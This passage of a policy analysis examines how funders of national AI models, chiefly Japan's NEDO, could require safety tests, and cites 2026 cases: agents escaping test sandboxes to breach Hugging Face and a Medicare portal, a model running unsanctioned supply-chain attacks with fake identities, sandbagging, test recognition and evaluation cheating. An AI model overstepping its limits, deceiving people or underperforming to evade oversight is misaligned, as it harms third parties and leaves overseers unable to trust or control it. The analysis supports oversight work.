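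The ministry's evaluation plan adds targets for the NEDO project. Researchers should have 30 papers accepted at leading conferences in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030, 80% of the state-supported Japanese companies working on AI for robots and other physical systems should be using the model. The ministry will also count private investment. It can check the papers against conference records, but for most of the other measures it relies on reports from the companies and interviews with them.

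The target most likely to affect safety is the number of releases. The developer should provide the weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. The contract is due in late August 2026, which leaves about seven months for the first release. According to the project summary, NEDO expects Noetra to release the weights within Japan while the project is running. A gate shortly before each release would be the funder's last chance to ask for tests while they could still prevent harm. But the gate's stated purpose is to judge the model's performance, and a developer at risk of missing its yearly target has a reason to limit discussion of other questions.

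Leaving out safety is easier to defend in the first year than later. The ministry wants the first model to match the basic performance of open models that Japanese companies already use. If it does only that, a criminal could get much the same help from an existing model, so an elaborate test for dangerous capabilities would probably find little new. Even then, the model could have faults of its own, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document.

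Later models are supposed to represent physical space and support robots, factory control and self-driving vehicles. A wrong prediction about how a load will move could then injure somebody, even if the model is no use to an attacker. The basic plan has no trigger for closer scrutiny as the model improves or is put to new uses. The yearly revision of goals would be a convenient time to add one.

### Safety in NEDO's advisory contract

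NEDO's specification for a separate advisory contract, *マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発にかかる国内外の最新技術動向及び開発成果最大化のための調査*, does mention safety. The contract is worth up to 2.8 billion yen and runs to March 2028. The contractor must follow developments in listed fields, including security and safety. It must also compare the project with its targets, identify shortcomings in areas such as training data, evaluation conditions and "safety design", and specify who should change what and by when.

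The contractor will also study good practice in Japan and abroad, then help write the criteria for the governing board and the stage gates. The gates could therefore include a safety criterion without any change to the basic plan. The specification's example of a criterion is a performance benchmark that includes energy performance, so officials have already decided to measure one quality besides capability, and safety would be an obvious second. Whether safety is included may depend on what the contractor's study finds.

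NEDO wants quarterly reports, half-yearly reviews and alert memos from the contractor, written for direct use in decisions at the gates. This gives the committee a source of information besides the developer. The alert memos could be particularly useful, because officials can learn between meetings about a newly discovered weakness in similar models. But a study of outside technology cannot show whether Noetra's model has that weakness, so somebody would still have to test the model.

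The contractor's other duties make it less independent. It will help carry out the changes it recommends, promote the use of the model by Japanese companies, build the project's public website and run events to present the results. A firm that is publicising the model may find it awkward to advise that the model isn't fit to release. NEDO could deal with this by giving safety reviews to a different firm. The contract's budget is less than 1% of the project's ceiling for fiscal 2026 alone, so a second contract would add little to the total cost.

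### Inspections, and the wider powers behind them

NEDO's ordinary inspections check spending, and an inspector can complete one correctly without learning anything about how the model behaves. According to its guide to how projects run, NEDO examines vouchers to see whether each cost was necessary for the work, and in the end pays only the costs it accepts.

Invoices can still reveal something about training. If Noetra rents processors and charges them to the project, the bills should show how many it used and for how long. An inspector could compare these figures with the plan and ask the engineers about any difference. There would be no voucher, however, for a run that the company paid for itself.

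The contract allows inspections that go beyond accounting. Under Article 14, NEDO can check whether the developer's reports match the plan, how machines are operating, and anything else about the work that it considers necessary. It can ask for supporting documents and inspect the premises of the developer and its subcontractors. Ministry officials may attend. NEDO can carry out these broader inspections for five years after the end of the fiscal year in which the contract ends, which is long enough to investigate a problem that users discover after release.

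The same article partly fills a gap in American and European terms concerning cloud providers. When NEDO needs to establish a fact, the developer must ask its suppliers for relevant reports and documents. A cloud provider could refuse, since only the developer has signed the contract, but the developer cannot decline to ask just because the access logs belong to someone else.

Article 14 makes surprise inspections difficult, because NEDO must tell the developer in advance where and when the inspection will take place and who will carry it out. The developer then prepares the papers and provides someone who can explain the work and the accounts. Under Article 4, NEDO can also demand reports on progress and methods, or send staff to be present while the work is carried out, and the article sets no notice period. If the findings make it particularly necessary, NEDO can give instructions after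 consulting the developer. An official who attends the weekly meeting on test results would probably learn more about safety than one who spends the same time reviewing invoices.

NEDO also has unusually strong property rights. Under special terms that took effect on 15 May 2026, NEDO owns the patents and other industrial property from the development work, and the copyright in programs, databases and works meant for licensing to others. The developer transfers these rights free of charge and can apply for a licence to use them. Standard US terms leave ownership with the recipient and reserve a licence for the government.

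NEDO does not necessarily receive a copy of a model it owns. To transfer a copyright, the developer sends a notice with either a digital copy of the work or a document giving details such as its title, author and date. Copyright also may not cover the model's weights at all. For testing, a clause requiring the developer to deliver named checkpoints would be more useful than owning them.

The rules on equipment may be more useful. Under the standard contract, NEDO owns equipment that the developer buys or makes for the project if it costs at least 500,000 yen and will last at least a year. The developer keeps and uses the equipment, but needs permission to use it for anything else. After registering it with NEDO, the developer must also report before moving it. If Noetra buys its processors with project money, using them for a private training run without permission would breach the contract,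 whatever model resulted. If Noetra rents the processors, it has no equipment to register.

Japan can keep patent applications secret when publication might harm national security, and this limits what developers disclose to NEDO. If an invention may fall in one of the sensitive fields covered by the secrecy system, the developer is not to give NEDO detailed technical information about it while an application is planned or under review, under the special terms. NEDO can ask for the details if it needs them to manage the project, unless the law forbids disclosure. This default is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means that officials may have to ask for some of the most sensitive material without knowing exactly what it contains.

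### Where a safety test could become binding

NEDO's special terms for the development work contain no clause on model safety, testing or safety incidents. Its special terms for the exploratory research cover only costs, subcontracting and which terms survive the contract. The standard contract governs everything else and requires the developer to follow an implementation plan, which NEDO and the winning bidder agree on between selection and signature. Safety tests could therefore be binding if the plan includes them, even though none of the selection criteria mentions them.

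Including safety tests in the plan would also make other parts of the contract apply to them. A developer needs NEDO's approval for a major change to the plan, but only has to give notice of a change that the agency has accepted as minor. If the plan required a test for biological misuse before release, dropping the test would probably be a major change, and an inspector could see that it was missing by comparing the final report with the plan. If the plan contained only performance targets, the developer could cancel the same test without anyone's approval.

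NEDO's rules on keeping records are weaker. The developer must keep its accounts, and the papers that prove or explain its spending, for five years after the fiscal year in which the contract ends. This might cover a log of processor hours, which could explain a rental bill, but it doesn't cover transcripts of the model's answers to a test, because they don't explain any spending. If NEDO wants to be able to read transcripts later, the plan should say how long the developer must keep them.

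The yearly report is about as slow as its American counterpart. The developer has until 31 May to report on the fiscal year that ended in March, so events can be up to fourteen months old when they are reported. The final report on the project's results may leave out unpublished inventions and papers, although NEDO can ask for more detailed material.

The standard contract has a faster procedure for serious trouble. The developer must notify NEDO immediately of an accident or other serious event that hinders the work, and explain its cause and effects within seven days. It must also report without delay if the project's results leak improperly to a third party, which should cover the theft of unreleased weights. A containment failure that engineers quickly repair might not have to be reported under these rules, or under the American duty to report significant developments.

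NEDO's examples for research institutes suggest what its officials count as an accident. In its *委託業務事務処理マニュアル（大学・国立研究開発法人等用）* (2026), an administrative manual for bodies such as AIST, not companies such as Noetra, NEDO asks for an email within 24 hours of an accident. The manual lists fires, explosions, chemical leaks, ambulance calls, reports to the authorities and press interest, and excludes minor equipment faults. An engineer reading this list after a model had briefly escaped its test environment could reasonably conclude that it didn't apply. NEDO could easily add an AI example.

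### South Korea's contest

South Korea chooses among competing teams in successive rounds. In August 2026, three of four teams passed a round that gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user assessment. Because the teams take the same tests, reviewers can compare their results and ask why one is far out of line. With a single commission, NEDO has to compare Noetra with foreign developers whose training it cannot inspect.

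The Korean scoring split has no separate share for safety. A safety test could count within the benchmarks or influence the experts' scores, but strengths elsewhere could offset a poor result. If safety made up a quarter of the benchmark score, for example, a team that failed every safety question would lose 10 points out of 100, and could recover them from users who found its model quick and helpful. Users may notice bad behaviour that a benchmark misses, but they are unlikely to find a capability they would never think to look for.

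Originality was a requirement for staying in the contest, and Naver Cloud was eliminated over it in January 2026, in a round that also removed NC AI. A high score on something else cannot make up for failing a requirement. Safety would also be better treated as a requirement than as a share of the points, at least for a short list of failures that nobody would accept in exchange for better performance.

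A model's origin also matters for safety. A developer that builds on somebody else's weights inherits tendencies that it did not train and may not have tested. If the developer misdescribes where the weights came from, the funder has reason to doubt the rest of its account.

Training records can help settle such a question. If a language model starts from random weights, its first predictions are no better than chance, so its initial error, measured in the usual way, is close to the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in its vocabulary, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A run that starts from a trained language model normally begins with a much lower error, which a reviewer could see on the first page of the log. This check would not detect a borrowed image-processing component, because the text error could still start at 11.5. Reviewers would have to compare that component with published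 models. NEDO's reviewers could use the same methods, since its call asks for experience of building models from scratch.

### Prizes and shares in Europe and Britain

A funder that awards a prize or buys shares makes its main decision before most of the work starts. The EUROPA consortium, for example, won its computing time based on its proposal. If it can use all of that time without further approval, the funder has no later instalment to withhold and no scheduled point at which to ask about test results.

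Grant-audit powers do not automatically apply to a prize winner, so any right to inspect would have to come from the contest rules or the terms for using the machines. EuroHPC could create its own gates by releasing the year's allocation in quarters, each after a short report on the tests completed. The machines' operators would already see usage and could compare it with the report. A delay between quarters would disrupt a training run in the middle of pretraining, so the gates would be better placed at natural breaks, such as between the end of pretraining and the start of reinforcement learning.

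Britain's ability to review a company's plans and progress depends on the form of its support. A shareholder with less than 2% of a company can expect financial information and whatever else its investment agreement provides. It could ask for a yearly safety report as a condition of investing, but once it has invested, it has little to bargain with unless the company wants more money. The start-ups that receive public computing time are easier to review because they need continued access to the machines. The state also has a right of first refusal on later investment in several of them, which gives officials a reason to examine those companies again. However, officials would mainly be judging whether the shares are worth buying, and a dangerous capability may not lower a company's value.

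### What plan reviews and stage gates can catch

Reviewers can find omissions in a plan while they are still easy to correct. For example, the schedule may have no safety tests or put them after the release date, or the plan may give nobody the authority to stop a run. Reviewers don't need access to the model to find these problems, but they do need a sufficiently detailed plan and a list of questions that includes safety. Even when the plan is good, they can't tell from it whether the work will go as planned.

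A stage gate compares the plan with results. It should catch a missing deliverable, and it may catch a test that the developer postponed until after the review. It is less likely to catch a fault that engineers have already repaired, or one that appears only in transcripts the committee hasn't seen. In Japan, the powers that could fill these gaps already exist in the contract, but the routine reviews use only some of them:

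| Review in Japan | Timing | Safety failure it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of the developer | Before the contract | Weak information security; unclear authority over decisions | Anything that depends on the trained model |
| Approval of the implementation plan | Before the contract and at major changes | No safety tests in the plan; a planned test that the developer wants to drop | Tests carried out badly |
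| Check-in | Quarterly, in the ministry's scheme | A late test; a risk that the developer chooses to raise | A fault that staff have repaired and not reported |
| Stage gate | Yearly or half-yearly | A missing result; performance far above or below the plan | A harmful tendency outside the benchmarks |
| Inspection of spending | During and after the contract | Unplanned use of rented processors | Privately funded runs; the model's behaviour |
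| NEDO staff on site | When NEDO considers it necessary | Rushed tests; problems that engineers discuss but do not write down | Whatever nobody on site has noticed |

NEDO's committee could use the entry on performance, at little cost, to decide when a model needs separate safety tests. A model that does much better than planned on reasoning or programming may also have become better at things nobody planned for. The committee could therefore agree in advance to require the tests before the weights are released if the model scores above a certain level. It will measure the model's general abilities anyway, and the developer could avoid the tests only by making its model look worse at the review that determines whether its funding continues.

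## Testing the model itself

A committee that requires safety tests before a release must also decide who will run them. If the developer runs them, the funder gets another report from the developer, limited to the questions the developer thought to ask. An outside tester can look for problems the developer did not consider.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that in its own tests Astra had never gone beyond the target it was authorised to attack, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had tried Astra on other simulated hacking exercises. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in 60 of AISI's 499 runs the model targeted simulated software projects outside its assignment. Both sets of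 figures may well be accurate, since the two organisations set different exercises. OpenAI included AISI's findings in the technical document that accompanied the model but not in the launch announcement, so a funder that read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

Outsiders may also bring skills that the developer's team lacks. In 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they combined the flaws with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). They might have missed this attack if their access had ended after the first analysis.

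The funding agreement should provide for testing the model, because the funder can't assume that a government institute will test it otherwise. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. A national model meant to catch up with existing open models could wait a long time to be tested.

### Levels of access

The minimum access a developer can give testers is the public interface its customers use, which lets them check whether the safeguards hold. At the end of 2025 AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time its testers needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But when a model refuses a dangerous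 request, testers cannot tell whether it has the knowledge to answer.

Testers can separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of its safeguards if the developer gives them a version without safeguards. When AISI tested Astra's conduct, it had the model's cyber classifiers turned off. These filters block unauthorised hacking, so testers would have seen less of what the model attempted with them on. The unprotected version is also the realistic one to test if a programme will publish its model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters.

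Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and these traces can show whether a bad action was a mistake. In a subset of runs that AISI selected as likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning always considered the limits of its task, so ignorance of the limits does not explain the attacks. A trace with no sign of wrongdoing is less informative. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to modify its reasoning, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Some successful simulated attacks came with no written reasoning.

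Testers with access to checkpoints can find a failure before the model is finished. This matters because risks now emerge during development, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns. Some developers already test at intermediate points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before outsiders get access. A funder could ask for its own tests at the same points.

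Testers who have a model's weights can retrain a copy to see whether a safeguard survives. In October 2026 AISI assessed open protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI found that it might not last if someone trained the models further. This test matters most for programmes that plan an open release, because anyone could then retrain the model, which customers of an online service usually can't do. Testers with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, which may help when its written reasoning is unreliable. They can work on the developer's machines or on a public cluster to reduce the risk of theft.

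By inspecting the training data, testers can find problems that no reasonable number of test questions would reveal. Somebody may have planted documents that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably never type it. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that such poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Testers can also check whether the data contains the answers to their tests. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark might be partly due to earlier exposure to the vulnerabilities in it.

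### From a threat to a result

Testers have to turn a broad worry, such as "the model could help hackers", into tasks that a model can pass or fail. AISI has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI counts a task as apprentice-level if a person needs less than a year of practice to do it, and as expert-level if they typically need at least ten years. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model has to carry out a whole intrusion. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average but completed a 32-step range in only 2 of 10 attempts, which suggests that a model can have most of the skills for an attack and still struggle to combine them.

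AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker. AISI ran every attempt without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault cut the other short. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

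AISI also disclosed that its own misconfiguration had given both Astra models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A funder should insist on this sort of detail, because a minister who saw only "12 out of 12" could easily conclude that no company was safe, while one who heard only about the misconfiguration might dismiss the result.

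### The supply-chain tests of September 2026

Zero Energy measured what a model can do when a tester tells it to attack, while AISI's report of 28 September examined whether Astra would attack without being asked. AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs during an earlier evaluation, and other laboratories had reported similar incidents.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave Astra, with its classifiers off, a difficult cyber challenge. They used other language models to simulate everything it could reach. When Astra ran a command or contacted a website, another model generated the response, so nothing left the simulation. The testers then looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

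GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

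The wording of the task made a large difference. When AISI changed the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, complete attacks became much rarer but did not stop. The figures OpenAI published at launch show the same pattern. The rate was 60 in 499 when the instructions did not address internet use and 2 in 500 when they forbade it.

The same model, Astra, scored 0% in OpenAI's exercises, 12% in AISI's earlier ones and 29.2% in the later report. These results show that Astra will sometimes attack strangers in a simulation when it has a hard task and loosely worded limits, which is enough to justify better containment and clearer instructions. They don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

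The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real environment. This also complicates the comparison with Sol, since the newer model may be better at spotting a simulation. But this explanation would only partly reassure a funder, because AISI pointed out that other models have wrongly declared a real environment to be simulated and then taken unauthorised actions in it.

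The scenario came from past incidents. AISI recommends building scenarios this way and thinks testers could do so on a much larger scale, but concedes that finding failures that no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question". A funder that asks for tests based on every known incident may therefore still have none for new kinds of failure.

### Why a pass proves little

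A model may fail a dangerous task because the testers did not try hard enough to get it to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes instead of twelve. AISI believes the models can probably do more than even this result shows. It has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. techUK, a British industry association, notes in its summary of an AISI report that better tools consistently raise scores on the institute's cyber tests. A developer in a hurry could run a short, cheap test and truthfully report that the model had failed.

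Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had three days with Astra. The model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It rarely misbehaved, but Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and the short time available. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. Disguising a test is hard even for a government institute. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures.

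A model may also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI conceded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A funder therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task or is holding back.

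Cheating also makes scores ambiguous. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but got 15 of those passes in a way the testers had prohibited. The score is 60% if the testers count those 15 as passes, 45% if they count them as failures, and 53% (45 of 85) if they drop them. If an agreement requires extra safeguards at 50%, the first and third methods would trigger them but the second would not. The best method depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about attackers might count the cheating as success, since an attacker wouldn't care about the rules, and should also read the transcripts. The parties should choose the method before they see any results.

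Even a well-designed test can miss rare failures. A tester who ran only 50 of AISI's simulations in which the instructions forbade internet use would have had about an 80% chance of seeing no attack.

Developers may also correct the behaviour that testers looked for without fixing its cause. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated one of the summer's incidents, suspected this when he saw several kinds of misconduct fall from high rates in Sol to almost nothing in Astra. Transformer reported that he called it "whack-a-mole". Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

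A poor performance can still be fairly good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model fails by a wide margin. A model that cannot do apprentice-level tasks with good tools, plenty of time and many attempts is unlikely to carry out an expert attack soon. Several co-funded models may fail this badly at first. Poor performance does not give similar reassurance about a model's conduct, because a weak model can be as prone to exceeding its instructions as a strong one.

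### Access that a developer can withhold

AISI could run these tests because OpenAI allowed it to. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That goodwill was not enough in the autumn of 2026.

In early September Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic explained that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director,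 and an American official described it as standard policy for new frontier models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The loss was partial and brief. AISI had already tested Astra, and ministers never confirmed that the loss extended beyond Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release, and The Indian Express reported that it was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing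 Trump Policy*. He declined to promise that the access would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A contractual right to test would have improved Britain's position in some respects. The developer would have had to provide access by a fixed date, and the funder could have withheld money if it didn't. A request from another government would not normally excuse a breach, so the developer would have had a reason to refuse the White House, or at least to ask for a formal order. But the developer would probably have had to obey a formal order, whatever its contracts said. The US government issued such an order earlier in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

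The right would also cover only the models that the agreement names. Britain could fund a domestic company and still have no right to test an American company's models. This is a smaller problem for the programmes in Japan and Europe, because officials there want to test the model they are paying for. If the developer trains it on public machines within the funder's jurisdiction, a foreign government has few ways to prevent a test. The funder should name the institute or company that will do the testing. A right that belongs only to the funding agency is of little use if its staff cannot run an evaluation and the developer may refuse to admit anyone else.

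### A minimum testing clause

The funder needs to schedule tests for when a bad result could still change what happens. Three points seem essential: the end of pretraining, just before staff begin to use the model with software tools, and just before release. The funder can use the stage gates to add another test whenever a model does much better than forecast. Internal use and release have to wait for the results, but training can continue because the testers work on a saved copy, so the developer need not leave expensive chips idle.

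No study establishes how many days are enough. Apollo's three days with Astra were too few for a firm conclusion about its conduct. Twelve runs of 15 hours each would take seven and a half days one after another. Testers can run them side by side, but they still need time to read the transcripts and repeat any runs with odd results. Ten working days for each of the early tests and twenty for the last would be a reasonable starting point. Noetra, the company developing Japan's model, would probably object to losing four of the roughly thirty weeks before its first release is due. A shorter period might be enough for that first model if it only matches existing ones.

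The testers should choose the tests, and the developer should not see the questions in advance. The US standards agency NIST set a precedent in July 2026 when it began a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A single funder could hardly afford to invent all its own tests, but running tests costs much less. At the median price, 12 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong with Britain to an international network of testing institutes, so their funders can ask the network for both tests and testers. The network completed its first joint guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI (2026).

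Testers have duties as well. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident, and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time. A developer can reasonably demand similar precautions before handing over a version of its model without safeguards.

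A minimum clause for one large model might read as follows:

1. The developer shall give the funder's testers access to the base model at the end of pretraining, to the first version that staff will use with software tools, and to the version it intends to release. It shall do the same for any checkpoint that exceeds the performance level in the plan.
2. The testers shall have ten working days with each version and twenty with the release version. Days on which the access does not work do not count. The developer shall not begin internal use with tools, or release the model, until the relevant period has ended.
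3. Access shall include a version without safeguards, complete reasoning traces and enough computing time for the longest planned test. If the developer will publish the weights, the testers may also retrain a copy on secure machines.
4. The funder shall appoint the testers, and the testers shall choose the tests. The developer may know the subjects but not the questions. It may object to a test only on security grounds and in writing.
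5. The developer shall not train the model on the tests. If it changes the release version after testing, it shall tell the funder, and the testers may repeat any test that the change could affect.
6. The testers shall send the funder and the developer the same report on the same day, with the transcripts, the time and computing they used, their method of counting cheating, and any sign that the model recognised a test.

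## Learning of failures between reviews

A funder needs some other way to learn of failures between scheduled tests and stage gates. In 2026, several AI models broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing, and their developers often found out weeks later. Nothing suggests that public money co-funded any of this work, but the cases show how long even a developer can take to notice a failure.

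### How the failures of 2026 came to light

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that its agents were taking a hacking test, ExploitGym, in an environment meant to have no internet access. They got out by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July because they expected to find material there that would help them with the test.

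Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual account activity in its research systems, and responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

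OpenAI had earlier chances to act. By 26 May agents had used another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages that agents were leaving for one another. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run misusing Artifactory, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents overloaded the service on 4 July, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the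 messages.

Australia waited longer, 84 days, to learn of a breach in a statistics portal for Medicare, its public health insurance. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 18 June, read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while investigating its models' past misconduct, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

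OpenAI emailed the news to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Regular contact with a company's leaders therefore does not replace a duty to report.

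After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had existed for about three months before anyone looked. If each incident occupied a single run, a funder that read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one.

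In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI officials knew of the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

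In September, Google confirmed an event that had taken place about four months earlier, in May. The dates don't show when Google found out about it.

No public funder was waiting for news of these events, so the table measures the detection lag up to the day the affected party, a government or the public learned of each event.

| Event | First to notice | Developer knew | Outsiders knew | Lag to developer | Lag to outsiders |
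|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 9 days | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 11 August | 10 September (Services Australia); 24 September (public) | 54 days | 84 days; 98 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | 23–24 July | 27 July (the organisations); 30 July (public) | About 3 months or more | 3–4 months |
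| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki, spring | Probably the wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages in June | Unclear | 4 September | Unclear | More than 2 months |
| Google's May event | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear | About 4 months |

A government may learn of a failure late because the company was slow to notice it, slow to report it, or both. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the government. A notification deadline can shorten only the second period. In the Hugging Face case, the delay arose within OpenAI, where a team had seen agents reach the internet 55 days before the company connected its agents with the attack.

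### Incident notification

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

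New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

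Applied to the Medicare breach, with 11 August as the day of discovery, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Relevant deadline | Latest reporting date | Would the breach have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
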